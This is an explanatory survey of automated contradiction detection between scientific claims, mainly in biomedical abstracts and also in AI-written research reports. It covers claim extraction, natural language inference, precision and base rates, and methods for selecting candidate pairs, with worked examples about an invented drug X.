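# Finding contradictions between scientific claims automatically, in the biomedical literature and in AI-written research reports

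## What it means for two scientific claims to contradict each other

Automated contradiction detection uses a computer program to find pairs of statements that cannot both be true. In science, the program extracts claims from papers, compares them two at a time and flags the pairs that conflict. Researchers have developed the method largely on biomedical papers. It could also check research reports written by AI systems and evaluation summaries, which report how an AI model did on tests. One example of an evaluation summary is the results section of a system card, the document a developer publishes to describe its model.

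Medical findings often conflict, partly because many teams test the same treatment on different kinds of patients, and often on too few of them. Journals also tend to publish striking early results faster than unremarkable ones, according to Alamri and Stevenson (2016) in *A corpus of potentially contradictory research claims from cardiovascular research abstracts*. They give the example of aspirin, which a 1974 study found helped to prevent heart attacks. Studies in 1975 and 1976 found little or no benefit, a 1978 study found a benefit again, and the dispute lasted about 20 years. In 2005, John Ioannidis found that later research had contradicted 16% of a sample of highly cited clinical studies. Da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024), in *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, found better results in a newer sample, where 20 of the 24 studies with a usable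 replication held up. Another 65 had no usable replication.

### Claims, and how two of them relate

A claim is a statement that a paper or report presents as a finding and that could be true or false. Finding claims is part of argument mining, the automatic identification of claims, the evidence offered for them and the links between the two. In *Argument Mining*, Lawrence and Reed (2019) describe the aim as learning why people hold a position as well as what the position is. According to *ArgBench* (2026), traditional systems work in stages: they cut the text into units, classify each unit by its role, decide which units are related, and name each relation, such as support or attack.

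*Argument Mining on Clinical Trials* (Mayer, Cabrio and colleagues) applies the first half of this sequence to trial abstracts. It separates evidence (an observation or measurement) from claims (the authors' concluding statements). In one glaucoma trial, the evidence includes the average eye pressure at the last visit, which was 18.2 mm Hg after laser treatment and 17.7 after drugs. The claim is that laser treatment is a safe and effective first therapy. A contradiction check needs both, because measurements can conflict just as conclusions can, so for this purpose a reported measurement also counts as a claim.

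Comparing two claims is a form of natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected 570,152 sentence pairs for this task. They showed people a photo caption and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, their sample answers described animals outdoors (entailment), puppies running to catch a stick (neutral) and the pets sitting on a couch (contradiction).

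Whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they describe the same event. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, one sentence reports that a boat sank in the Pacific, and another reports that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The two contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking. The researchers mostly removed this ambiguity by using photographs to tie both sentences of each pair to the same scene. Two clinical trials of a drug, however, are always separate events. Each team can truthfully report what happened to its own patients, and in that narrow sense their reports never conflict. They conflict only as answers to a general question, such as whether the drug works in patients of a given kind.

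Two claims contradict each other if they cannot both be true when read as being about the same thing under the same conditions. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), which looks for conflicts between peer reviews, uses the strict "cannot" in its instructions to a language model and adds that a contradiction may be implicit. Alamri and Stevenson require only that the claims be unlikely to both be true, because scientists hedge. "May lower the risk" and "may raise the risk" are logically compatible, but a doctor would want to know that the literature contains both.

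### One pair of claims, changed step by step

Take an invented claim about an invented drug.

*Claim A (invented): In adults with high blood pressure, 10 mg of drug X a day lowers blood pressure more than placebo after 12 weeks.*

Now set different versions of a second claim against it, all of them invented as well.

| Change | Claim B (invented) | Relation to claim A |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | In adults with high blood pressure, 10 mg of drug X a day does not lower blood pressure more than placebo after 12 weeks. | Contradiction |
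| Opposite direction | In adults with high blood pressure, 10 mg of drug X a day raises blood pressure compared with placebo after 12 weeks. | Contradiction |
| Different population | In children with high blood pressure, 10 mg of drug X a day does not lower blood pressure more than placebo after 12 weeks. | Context-dependent disagreement |
| "No significant effect" | In adults with high blood pressure, 10 mg of drug X a day had no significant effect on blood pressure compared with placebo after 12 weeks. | Not a contradiction on this wording alone |

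Contradictions are easiest to detect when one claim negates the other, but programs can rely too much on the negation itself. Makhervaks, Gillis and Radinsky (2023) noticed in *Clinical Contradiction Detection* that models tended to call a pair contradictory whenever a negation appeared, so they built a second version of their test set without negation words.

The opposite-direction version has no "not" in it, so a program has to recognize that raising and lowering exclude each other. In real papers the opposition can be much harder to see. Makhervaks and colleagues give a pair in which one sentence reports improvements in left ventricular hypertrophy (a thickened heart muscle) with the drug valsartan, and the other reports that doxazosin can increase left ventricular diameter. It takes some medical knowledge to see that the first outcome is good and the second bad. But the pair doesn't meet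 the definition of a contradiction, because the sentences concern two different treatments and can both be true. The paper describes both drugs as ACE inhibitors, but valsartan is an angiotensin receptor blocker and doxazosin is an alpha blocker.

If claim A or claim B were about children instead of adults, both could be true. They would then be a context-dependent disagreement, which is a pair of claims that look contradictory but are compatible because the studies differ in population, dose, outcome or another condition. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) gives the example of a drug that raises a protein in one paper and lowers it in another. Both papers could be right if they differ in dose, tissue, time point or measurement.

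Papers often leave out the condition under which a claim holds. One abstract in Alamri and Stevenson's collection found no support for a major role of fish in preventing heart failure, but did not specify the kind of fish. Another found less heart failure among older adults who ate tuna or other baked or broiled fish, but not among those who ate fried fish. The two agree about fried fish but conflict about tuna, so whether they contradict each other depends on the question. Alamri and Stevenson made the question explicit by having a medically trained annotator write a yes/no question for each group of studies. Other annotators marked each study's claim as a yes or a no, and opposite answers counted as a potential contradiction. Alamri and Stevenson deliberately ignored further context to keep the problem tractable, so claims with opposite answers may not actually contradict each other.

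"No significant effect" is the version that misleads people as well as programs. By the usual convention it means that, if the drug did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than one time in 20. A small trial can easily return that result for a drug that works. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology*, went back to 35 fertility trials and calculated how much better the data fitted an effect than no effect. In 22 trials the data supported no effect. In four others the result was non-significant and the data were inconclusive either way. Both groups could use the same phrase in an abstract, and the phrase does not tell a reader which group a trial is in. (Whether the numbers from two trials are statistically compatible is a separate check from reading their sentences.)

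Authors often treat a non-significant result as showing no effect. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* estimates, from ten journals, that 78% of articles published in 2021 that discussed a non-significant result probably did so. If claim B had been written as "drug X has no effect on blood pressure", it would contradict claim A. A program would be right to flag the two sentences as contradictory, even if the data behind them were compatible.

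### The four steps of the method

A working example is the set of labelled claim pairs that Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues (2026), in *BioDivergence*, built from biomedical abstracts.

1. **Extract claims.** A rule-based program pulled 527,907 claims out of 139,792 abstracts.
2. **Select candidate pairs.** A candidate pair is two claims selected for comparison because they seem to be about the same question. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of claims, so nobody compares them all. Hossain and colleagues searched for claims with similar meaning, ranked the pairs by signs of disagreement such as negation, and kept 50,000.
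3. **Classify each pair.** For most of the labels they used a small language model, Qwen2.5 7B, which chose among six types, including direct contradiction, contextual contradiction (their name for a context-dependent disagreement) and no conflict.
4. **Explain or dismiss the conflict.** The model also named the conditions that differed, such as geography or laboratory method, and wrote a short account of how both claims could hold or why the tension remained.

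Real systems merge or reorder these steps. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes SCEPTER, a tool for clinicians that combines the second and third steps into one rule. The rule flags two claims if their texts have a similarity score between 0.5 and 0.8 and they assert opposite relations. It treats claims that score above 0.8 as duplicates, whatever relations they assert. This looks risky, because adding "not" to claim A changes so little of the text that the two versions could score as duplicates. Zeevi and colleagues propose that a program decide whether two findings are comparable before it gives any verdict, which moves part of the fourth step ahead of the third.

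Mistakes in one step also affect later steps. If the first step misses a claim, no later step can compare it with anything. An end-to-end score includes these losses because it covers the whole process from raw text to flagged pairs, while a score on pairs supplied in advance does not. The two are easy to confuse when a paper reports a single number.

### Three uses

The most familiar use of contradiction detection is comparing claims across papers. When two trials of drug X disagree, neither team has necessarily made a mistake, and the flagged contradiction is a reason to look at the science more closely.

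An internal contradiction is a contradiction between two statements in the same document, and it usually means there is an error. Suppose the abstract of a drug X trial gives the average fall in blood pressure as 8 mm Hg and the results section gives 5 mm Hg, for the same patients at the same time point. At least one of the numbers is wrong. Both statements are about the same trial, so the hard question of whether two studies are comparable rarely comes up, although a report can still describe several subgroups or dates.

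The third use compares a report with its sources. If an AI-written review states that a trial found a benefit from drug X, but the cited paper states that it found none, the review is wrong because it misreports its source. This use also needs the neutral label, because a review can attribute to a paper something that the paper never mentions, which is an error but not a contradiction. Hossain and colleagues treat checking a claim against a source passage as a separate task with its own test sets.

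A report can pass one of these checks and fail another. It may be internally consistent but misstate every source, or it may describe two conflicting papers accurately but contradict itself because it presents both their findings as true.

### Scores and the base rate

To score a program, researchers run it on pairs of claims that people (or, increasingly, a language model) have labelled. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are real contradictions. Recall is the share of real contradictions that the program flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low whenever either is low. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-contradictory pairs that the program flags, and the base rate is the share of compared pairs that are real contradictions.

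These quantities fit together. Call the base rate b, recall r and the false-alarm rate f. Among N pairs there are b·N contradictions, of which the program flags r·b·N. The remaining (1−b)·N pairs produce f·(1−b)·N false alarms. Divide the correct flags by all the flags, and N drops out:

**precision = b·r / (b·r + (1−b)·f)**

Suppose a program catches 90% of contradictions and wrongly flags 10% of other pairs. On a balanced test with 100 contradictions and 100 other pairs, it raises 90 correct flags and 10 false ones, so its precision is 90%. On 10,000 pairs of which 1% are contradictions, the same program catches 90 of the 100 contradictions but wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 other pairs. Its precision falls to about 8%, and its F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.15.

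The share of pairs that are contradictions varies widely between published test sets. In the main test set of Makhervaks and colleagues, it is 24% (55 of 227 pairs), and the imaginary program would reach a precision of 74%. In an older version of the Hossain test set, it is only 0.28% (7 direct contradictions in 2,500 pairs), and about one in 40 of the program's flags would be correct. That base rate may be too low, since a small model assigned the labels, and a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, found direct contradictions substantially more often when it relabelled a sample of the newer version. On the other hand, those pairs had already passed a filter for signs of disagreement, so contradictions are probably even rarer among unfiltered pairs. Alamri and Stevenson also selected for disagreement, picking 40 systematic reviews because a chart in each suggested conflicting results, but the annotators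 found no contradictory claims in 16 of them.

The formula also holds only if r and f stay the same from one collection to the next, which they may not. A good second step leaves mostly pairs that differ only in dose or age group, which are harder to rule out as contradictions than pairs on unrelated topics. At a base rate of 0.28% and a recall of 90%, a program would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.25%, or one in 400, for even half of its flags to be right.

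## Extracting claims from papers and reports

A contradiction check starts by turning text into a list of claims, each clear enough to compare with a claim from another document. Programs do this in four main ways: they sort sentences by role, label the parts of an argument, reduce sentences to subject-relation-object triples, or prompt a language model to list the claims. Many current systems combine several of these methods.

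### Sorting sentences by role

A role classifier takes an abstract's sentences in order and labels each one as background, objective, method, result or conclusion. A contradiction check can then keep only the results and conclusions, so that it doesn't treat a hypothesis in the background as a finding.

Claim extraction worked well on abstracts before 2025. *Large Language Models for Argument Mining in Biomedical Literature* (Lan, 2025) describes a set of 800 biomedical abstracts in which annotators could give a sentence more than one role. In 2024 Lan and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma-2b, on part of this set, and it reached an F1 of 0.907 on the 160 test abstracts. Without this training, the same model scored 0.733 with five worked examples in its prompt and 0.476 with none.

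Newer work looks more narrowly for sentences that state the authors' own findings. In *RIGOURATE* (2026), a panel of language models voted on each sentence in papers' abstracts and introductions, yielding 10,641 claims. Removing any one model barely changed the outcome, but this shows only that the models agree with one another. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (Verma, Lüking and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people. Four experts read 294 sentences from full papers on sentiment analysis (software that judges whether a text is positive or negative) and found claims in 113 of them. A majority vote of Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B identified these sentences with an F1 of 0.864. This is lower than Lan's figure, but the task is different and the text is not limited to abstracts.

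### Labelling claims, premises and links

A single sentence can contain both a measurement and a conclusion, so argument mining labels exact spans of text, called components, as claims or premises (evidence). It outputs the components and the links between them.

The standard biomedical collection for extracting claims is AbstRCT, which Mayer, Cabrio and Villata (2020), in *Transformer-based Argument Mining for Healthcare Applications*, built from 659 abstracts of randomized trials. It contains 2,808 premises, 1,390 claims and 2,601 links, of which 2,259 are "support" and 342 are "attack". An attack is not necessarily a contradiction. One abstract reports that acupuncture patients had 0.8 fewer hot flashes a day than patients who got a sham treatment, but that the difference was not statistically significant. AbstRCT marks the second statement as attacking the first, although both are true.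 Every link is within a single abstract, so the collection can be used to train a program to find claims but not conflicts between papers.

Mayer and colleagues' best system reached an F1 of 0.87 for finding and labelling components and 0.68 for links. The human annotators also agreed less about links than about components. In *Argument Mining in BioMedicine* (December 2024), Cabessa, Hernault and Mushtaq gave Llama 3 models components that people had already marked and asked only whether each was a claim or a premise. On cancer abstracts, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.698 without examples and 0.912 with them, and training on AbstRCT raised the best score to 0.935.

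*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, May 2026) reports a much lower F1 of 0.60 for finding components, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini without training them on AbstRCT. A 2022 system that was trained on it scored 0.71. The 2026 paper counts a component as correct only if it matches the annotators' version exactly. Other papers score word by word, which gives higher numbers, as *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025) points out. Exact boundaries matter little for a contradiction check, because a claim is the same with or without "however" in front of it. When given the correct components, the 2026 system found links with an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.40 for the 2022 system, which had to find the components itself.

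### Subject-relation-object triples

A triple extractor turns a sentence into statements with three slots. The best-known biomedical one is SemRep, a rule-based program from the U.S. National Library of Medicine. It splits the text into sentences, works out their grammar, matches the noun phrases to entries in a medical vocabulary and applies rules to find the relation between them, according to *Enhancing the coverage of SemRep using a relation classification approach*. *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep* gives the example of a sentence reporting that an MRI scan revealed a small stroke in the left internal capsule, a part of the brain. SemRep turns it into two triples, one stating that MRI diagnoses this kind of stroke and the other giving the stroke's location.

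Simple rules can compare triples because they all use the same vocabulary, but anything that doesn't fit into the three slots is lost. *Text summarization as a decision support aid* gives an example in which the input sentence says that results "suggest the possibility of" treating endometrial cancer with the drug cetuximab. SemRep's output is "cetuximab TREATS endometrial carcinoma", without the hedge.

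SemRep also misses many claims. *SemaTyP*, a drug-discovery project, reports that SemRep has a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.55, for an F-score of 0.63. To remove errors, the project dropped every triple that SemRep had extracted only once, which cut the total from 39.1 million to 17.7 million. That may be sensible for finding well-supported links between drugs and diseases, but in a contradiction check it could remove the claim from the only study that disagrees.

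Extracting triples is still difficult for language models. Verma and colleagues tested their three models on filling in the slots for sentences that the models had correctly recognized as claims. The best model, Qwen3.6-27B, reached an F1 of 0.79 for subjects, 0.60 for relations and 0.55 for objects. Human annotators also had difficulty, especially with the relation, where their agreement was only 0.46 (1 is perfect). For one sentence, three annotators chose three different relations. Difficulty with relations is a problem because the relation usually determines whether two claims conflict.

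### Prompting a language model

Early extraction programs looked for clue words. Groza and Popa searched breast cancer papers for phrases such as "therefore" and "we can conclude that" in *Mining Arguments from Cancer Documents Using Natural Language Processing and Ontologies* (2016). They report F-measures between 0.71 and 0.86 for finding conclusions. Today a developer can describe in plain language what a claim is and have a model extract the claims. In *PaperTrail* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a paragraph and ten worked examples, then returns a list of claims, possibly empty, with each claim limited to a single assertion.

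What counts as a claim depends on the extraction instructions. *Drift Inspector* (2026) uses a prompt that keeps new methods, datasets and findings but excludes background, claims from earlier work and bare scores. A separate LLM judge then looks for claims that are too general, unsupported or unclear on their own. These rules suit *Drift Inspector*, which tracks what papers contribute. A tool that checks evaluation summaries for contradictions would need to keep the bare scores, since most of the content it compares would be scores.

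*Peerify* (2026) compared several models as claim extractors on peer-review comments. GPT-5-mini reached an F1 of 0.915, o4-mini 0.895 and the much smaller Qwen3-4B 0.707. Qwen3-4B's precision was 0.889, which implies a recall of about 0.59, so most of what it extracted was right but it missed about four claims in ten. *Peerify* still chose it, partly because the larger models cost more to run. It would be a poor choice for a contradiction check, because users can't tell from the output that a claim is missing.

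### Splitting sentences and making claims stand alone

Scientists put several findings into one sentence. Mayer and colleagues found this very often in concluding sentences, and their program sometimes mislabelled the boundaries between claims. An extractor has to split such a sentence into single claims and rewrite each one so that a reader can understand it without the rest of the paper.

Suppose an invented abstract explains that a trial gave adults with high blood pressure either 10 mg of drug X a day or placebo for 12 weeks. It goes on:

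*Drug X lowered blood pressure more than placebo and may have reduced headaches, but in patients over 75 it did not lower blood pressure and caused more falls. (invented)*

| After splitting | After rewriting |
|---|---|
| Drug X lowered blood pressure more than placebo. | In adults with high blood pressure, 10 mg of drug X a day lowered blood pressure more than placebo after 12 weeks. |
| Drug X may have reduced headaches. | In adults with high blood pressure, 10 mg of drug X a day may have reduced headaches compared with placebo over 12 weeks. |
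| In patients over 75 it did not lower blood pressure. | In patients over 75 with high blood pressure, 10 mg of drug X a day did not lower blood pressure more than placebo after 12 weeks. |
| It caused more falls. | In patients over 75 with high blood pressure, 10 mg of drug X a day caused more falls than placebo over 12 weeks. |

The dose and the duration come from an earlier sentence, and the words "in patients over 75" have to go into two claims although they appear only once. Each of these qualifiers can get lost, with different results:

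- **Subgroup.** Without "over 75", the third claim becomes "drug X did not lower blood pressure more than placebo". It now contradicts the first claim, which comes from the same sentence.
- **Dose.** Another trial may have found that 2 mg of drug X does nothing. If the extractor drops both doses, the two trials seem to contradict each other.
- **Hedge.** Without "may have", the second claim flatly contradicts any paper that found no effect on headaches. The original sentence only raised a possibility.

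A missed claim can cause the opposite error. If the extractor overlooks the claim about falls at the end of the sentence, and another trial reports that the same dose reduced falls in the same age group, the check will miss the contradiction.

Splitting can also go too far. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that splitting has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but one could keep splitting until one reached "California exists". Their extractor, Claimify, first drops sentences that contain nothing verifiable, then checks the rest for ambiguity, and only then splits them into claims. It puts inferred context in square brackets so that readers can tell it apart from the original wording. If the context doesn't settle what a sentence means, Claimify discards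 the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This guards against false contradictions but loses some claims.

Stand-alone claims can help a program detect contradictions. Lan gives the example of two cardiology papers whose claim sentences were too vague to compare. With some context added, the sentences clearly showed that both papers had found no link between a particular immune-system gene variant and a form of heart disease. Lan then tested this on pairs of cardiology claims, labelled by whether they gave the same answer to a yes/no question. A classifier trained on the original sentences had an F1 score of 0.857, pooled over both labels. When Llama-3.1-8B added relevant facts from the surrounding text, the score rose to between 0.863 and 0.911, depending on which examples were in the prompt. The top of that range probably overstates the method's benefit. Adding all of the surrounding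 text instead lowered the score to 0.829.

### Abstracts and full text

Most of these systems read abstracts, which are short, easy to obtain and contain the main findings. Full papers contain far more, but the number of claims depends on how a claim is defined. One collection that Verma and colleagues used for comparison has one to five central claims per paper. Their own rule, which is limited to sentences that name something like a task, dataset or method, gives about 32. An older collection with claims marked throughout the text averages 205. Checking every pair of claims in a paper for contradictions would take 496 comparisons for 32 claims and 20,910 for 205.

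Accuracy can also vary between parts of a paper. Qwen3.6-27B found 76% of the claims in results and later sections but only 42% of those in abstracts and conclusions, so a check that relied on it alone would often miss the main findings. Mayer and colleagues' program produced many more false links when they tried it on full articles, though they had no labelled articles to measure the increase.

A program that works sentence by sentence misses the numbers in tables and figures. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, gave 18 whole papers to seven language models. The papers, some from the 1980s, reported how strongly calcium binds to troponin C, a protein in heart muscle. For each measurement, the models had to report two binding values and five conditions, such as the temperature and how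 the scientists prepared the protein. GPT-5.5 did best, with 95.7% of the items correct.

The models extracted numbers more accurately than experimental conditions. Across all seven models, the binding values were right in at least 99% of cases, but the type of protein preparation was right in only 80.7%. (Another breakdown in the same paper puts the binding values at 93% to 97%.) A correct number attached to the wrong preparation is another case of a lost qualifier, and it can make two compatible measurements look contradictory. In some of the hardest papers, values in the tables disagreed with the main text. Two papers existed only as scanned images, and the text-recognition software garbled their exponents.

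### Catching errors by extracting again

Romanov and colleagues ran each model five times on every paper. On average, 76.4% of the items were right in all five runs, 4.4% were wrong in all five, and 19.2% were right in only some runs. Repeating the extraction can expose these inconsistent errors, but not those that a model makes every time. The score from a single run can also be misleading. Kimi K2.6 scored 95.2% in one run and between 78% and 80% in the other four.

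A different model may not make the same mistakes as the first. On one of the 18 papers, Claude Opus 4.7 got nothing right, while Kimi K2.6 scored 94.3%. Comparing models also revealed mistakes in the human reference data, including a wrong temperature and a wrong conversion factor, where nearly all the models disagreed with the reference.

Romanov and colleagues used a simpler task to test whether a split vote is a useful warning. Models answered 23 yes/no questions about what each of ten papers on lab-grown brain tissue had reported. When all five runs of a model gave the same answer, it matched the human reviewers 93.2% of the time. Agreement fell to 65.0% when the runs split four to one, and to 55.2% when they split three to two. The majority answer from five different models matched the reviewers 93.3% of the time, compared with 89.2% for one model run five times. These figures exclude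 the fifth of cases in which the two reviewers disagreed, which were probably the hardest. The results also may not carry over to extracted claims, because two models can word the same claim differently, and someone has to match the versions before counting votes.

In the experiment by Verma and colleagues, which did involve claims, the vote of three models was not significantly better than Gemma-4-31B alone. However, at least one of the three models found 111 of the 113 claim sentences. A contradiction check might therefore work better if it kept every claim that any model found and sent the disputed ones to a person, instead of keeping only those that a majority found. More sentences would be wrongly marked as claims, but the person could remove them, and fewer real claims would be lost before anyone could check them.

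### AI-written reports compared with trial abstracts

The closest test to an AI-written report used 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, from which Metropolitansky and Larson extracted claims using Claimify, running on GPT-4o. The answers supported 99% of the extracted claims, and the claims covered 87.6% of the answers' verifiable details. VeriScore, another method running on GPT-4o, produced claims that were just as well supported but covered only 56.1% of the details, so a method can invent few claims and still miss many. Claimify also sometimes left out context that mattered. For about 12% of its claims, adding context changed a fact-checking program's verdict. GPT-4o is well behind current models, so these figures would probably be better today.

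None of these studies measured extraction on AI-written research reports. Such reports are usually clean digital text in modern wording, without the scanned pages and outdated terms that caused problems for Romanov and colleagues. Their sentences should be no harder to split than those of a trial abstract.

Rewriting claims to stand alone is likely to be harder in reports than in abstracts, mainly because reports are longer. The abstracts in Lan's collection average ten sentences. Romanov and colleagues had AI research agents write reports, and those by one agent, Edison, averaged about 10,000 words, roughly twice as long as those by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a report of that length, a claim may depend on a term or a group of patients defined several pages away. Bulleted lists are also difficult, because the meaning of an item can depend on the line that introduces the list. Metropolitansky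 and Larson mention an item that reads only "Investing in renewable energy sources", which could be a recommendation or a description of what a company did.

Sorting sentences by role is also less useful for AI-written reports. In the papers that Verma and colleagues studied, 95% of the extracted claims were about the paper's own work, and several extractors deliberately discard all other claims. An AI-written literature review consists mostly of other people's findings, so these extractors would discard most of it. The extractor has to keep those findings and record whose they are. When a report accurately describes one trial that found a benefit from drug X and another that found none, dropping the trials' names makes the report appear to contradict itself.

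## Finding the pairs worth comparing

Once a program has a list of claims, it has to decide which ones to compare. Each of n claims forms a pair with each of the n − 1 others, and counting this way includes every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

**n(n − 1)/2**

A report with 120 claims contains 7,140 possible pairs of claims. The 527,907 claims that Hossain and colleagues extracted for *BioDivergence* would give about 139 billion pairs, and a program making a thousand comparisons a second would need more than four years to check them all.

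### Giving all the claims to one model

One shortcut is to put all the claims into a single prompt and ask a language model to list the contradictions. That takes only one request, but the model still has to relate every claim to every other one.

*No More Free Lunch* (Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues, 2026) studies how much harder this gets as the text grows. It defines a measure called corpus task complexity, which assumes an oracle that correctly answers any question about a small piece of text, such as whether two given claims contradict each other. The measure is the rate at which the number of questions a program must ask the oracle grows with the number of documents, N, if the program asks as few as possible. One question per document is enough to find out when Ralph Lauren founded his company, so the number of questions grows in proportion to N. Finding all contradictions can, in the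 worst case, require a question about every pair, so the number grows with N². Singhal and colleagues point out that prior knowledge or structure in the collection can lower the number, and every method of selecting candidate pairs relies on this.

In September 2026 they tested whether the measure predicts how well language models do. Twelve of their 22 tasks need only one pass through the documents. The work in the other ten grows faster as the documents get longer, mostly because they need pairwise comparison. For each task they trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, and tested it on texts of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Between the shortest and longest texts, the average score fell from 0.910 to 0.788 on the one-pass tasks and from 0.851 to 0.511 on the others.

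One of the ten tasks is to find contradictions among claims from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. Each test hides three contradictory pairs among unrelated claims. The shortest texts typically contain 56 claims, or 1,540 pairs, and the longest 762 claims, or 289,941 pairs. Contradictions therefore drop from about one in 500 pairs to about one in 97,000. The paper plots the scores for this task as curves, without exact figures.

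The most useful of these is about attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates the tokens of a text to one another. Full attention can relate any two tokens, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Block-sparse attention needs less computation because it processes each document separately and lets only the question and the answer attend to all of them. On one-pass tasks, it did about as well as full attention. On the other ten tasks, it lowered scores by an average of 27% at 2,000 tokens and 66% at 32,000. A model that is very good at looking things up in long documents may therefore be poor at finding contradictions in them.

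Singhal and colleagues also made a one-pass version of the contradiction task, in which the model receives one claim of a contradictory pair and has to find the other. With block-sparse attention, the gap between the two versions widened as the texts got longer. They also tested models trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens on texts of 128,000 tokens. The models kept between 28% and 100% of their 32,000-token scores on the one-pass tasks, and between 4% and 14% on the others, including the original contradiction task.

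Larger models would probably score higher on all of this. But the contradictions are artificial, and Singhal and colleagues expect real ones to be much harder to find. Qwen3-14B wrote one sentence of each pair, and the two sentences don't always strictly contradict each other. In one pair, the real sentence describes 122 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, about a quarter of whom gained or lost a certain antibody within a year or so. In the artificial sentence, levels of the antibody stayed stable in 95.6% of 122 patients. Both sentences can be true if they describe different groups of patients.

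### Ways to cut the number of pairs

The alternative is to compare only a small set of candidate pairs. The simplest way to choose them is to **group the claims** and compare only claims in the same group. If 120 claims fall into 12 groups of ten, there are 540 pairs to compare instead of 7,140. Alamri and Stevenson could group claims by research question because they started from systematic reviews, each of which addresses a particular question. Where no review exists, a program can group claims by drug and disease if it recognizes different names for the same thing, as SemRep does with its medical vocabulary.

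If a program compares claims only within groups, it will miss contradictions between claims in different groups. For example, one paper may report that valsartan lowers blood pressure in certain patients, and another that angiotensin receptor blockers, the class that includes valsartan, don't. A program that groups claims by the exact drug would never compare the two. Grouping by class would fix this, but it would also produce many pairs about different drugs.

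**Embedding similarity** needs no predefined groups. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program compares each claim only with its nearest neighbours, the claims whose embeddings are most similar to its own. With five neighbours each, 120 claims give at most 600 pairs, and the number of pairs grows in proportion to the number of claims. A good index finds the neighbours without measuring the distance between every two claims.

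A program can also **follow citations**, an approach associated with *ClaimFlow* (2026). Authors who dispute an earlier finding usually cite it, and the sentence containing the citation often explains how the two results relate. This approach misses disagreements the authors didn't know about, such as those between papers published at the same time or in fields whose researchers don't read each other's work. Citations are much more useful for checking a report against its sources, because they supply the pairs directly. A report with 120 claims and one citation for each needs only 120 comparisons, although the program still has to find the right passage in each cited paper.

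Finally, a program can **combine several signals into a weighted score**. Hossain and colleagues ranked pairs of similar claims by four signs of disagreement: a reversal of direction, a negation, a mismatch between the things named, and cues that the study conditions differ. They ranked the pairs separately in five fields of biomedicine, including oncology and infectious disease, and kept at most 10,000 pairs per field.

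A worked example shows what such a ranking does. The weights and all the values below are invented, and the formula is simpler than a real one would be:

**score = 0.4 × similarity + 0.3 × reversal + 0.1 × negation + 0.1 × mismatch + 0.1 × conditions**

Similarity ranges from 0 to 1, and every other signal is 1 if the program detects it and 0 if not. Claim A is again the invented claim that, in adults with high blood pressure, 10 mg of drug X a day lowers blood pressure more than placebo after 12 weeks. The program keeps pairs that score at least 0.5.

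| Second claim (invented) | Similarity | Signals detected | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the same patients, the same dose raises blood pressure compared with placebo. | 0.90 | Reversal | 0.36 + 0.3 = 0.66 | Yes |
| In children, the same dose does not lower blood pressure more than placebo. | 0.85 | Negation, conditions | 0.34 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.54 | Yes |
| In the same patients, the same dose reduces blood pressure more than placebo. | 0.95 | None | 0.38 | No |
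| In the same patients, blood pressure after 12 weeks was the same on the same dose as on placebo. | 0.70 | None | 0.28 | No |

The score correctly drops the third claim, which agrees with claim A, even though it is the most similar of the four. But it also drops the fourth, which contradicts claim A without using a negation or an opposite verb, and a later step can't recover it. The score keeps the second claim, whose disagreement with claim A is only context-dependent, but a later step can still dismiss it.

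When researchers use a weighted score to build a test set, they tend to leave out contradictions that trigger none of the score's signals. A program can therefore reach high recall on the test set and still miss such contradictions in the literature.

### Why similarity search misses opposites

Most of these methods rely on similarity somewhere, and similarity is a poor guide to contradiction for two reasons. The first is that adding "not" to a claim barely changes its text and tends not to change its embedding much either, which is also the weakness of the similarity rule in SCEPTER, the tool for clinicians. A search for "drug X lowers blood pressure" will probably find a paper that denies it, but it will also find every paper that agrees, and similarity gives no basis for ranking the dissenting paper higher. If 50 papers agree and one dissents, the program may never check the dissenting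 one.

Other contradictory claims don't resemble each other. Mottin, Mottaz and colleagues point out in *SIB Text-Mining group at TREC BioGen 2025* that "X is due to Y" conflicts with both "X is not due to Y" and "X is due to Z". A paper about Z may hardly mention Y, so a search for similar text can easily miss it.

Mottin and colleagues took part in the 2025 BioGen track of TREC, a long-running series of competitions for search systems. In one task, a system receives a biomedical question and one sentence from an answer to it, and must search PubMed for up to three papers that support the sentence and up to three that contradict it. Contradicting papers take priority.

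Another participating team, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), had no labelled examples for this task, so they developed the system in *Negation is Not Semantic* on SciFact, a collection of 5,183 abstracts labelled by whether they support or contradict particular claims. They compared five designs on 188 test cases, 124 about support and 64 about contradiction. They scored the designs by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the first correct result is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

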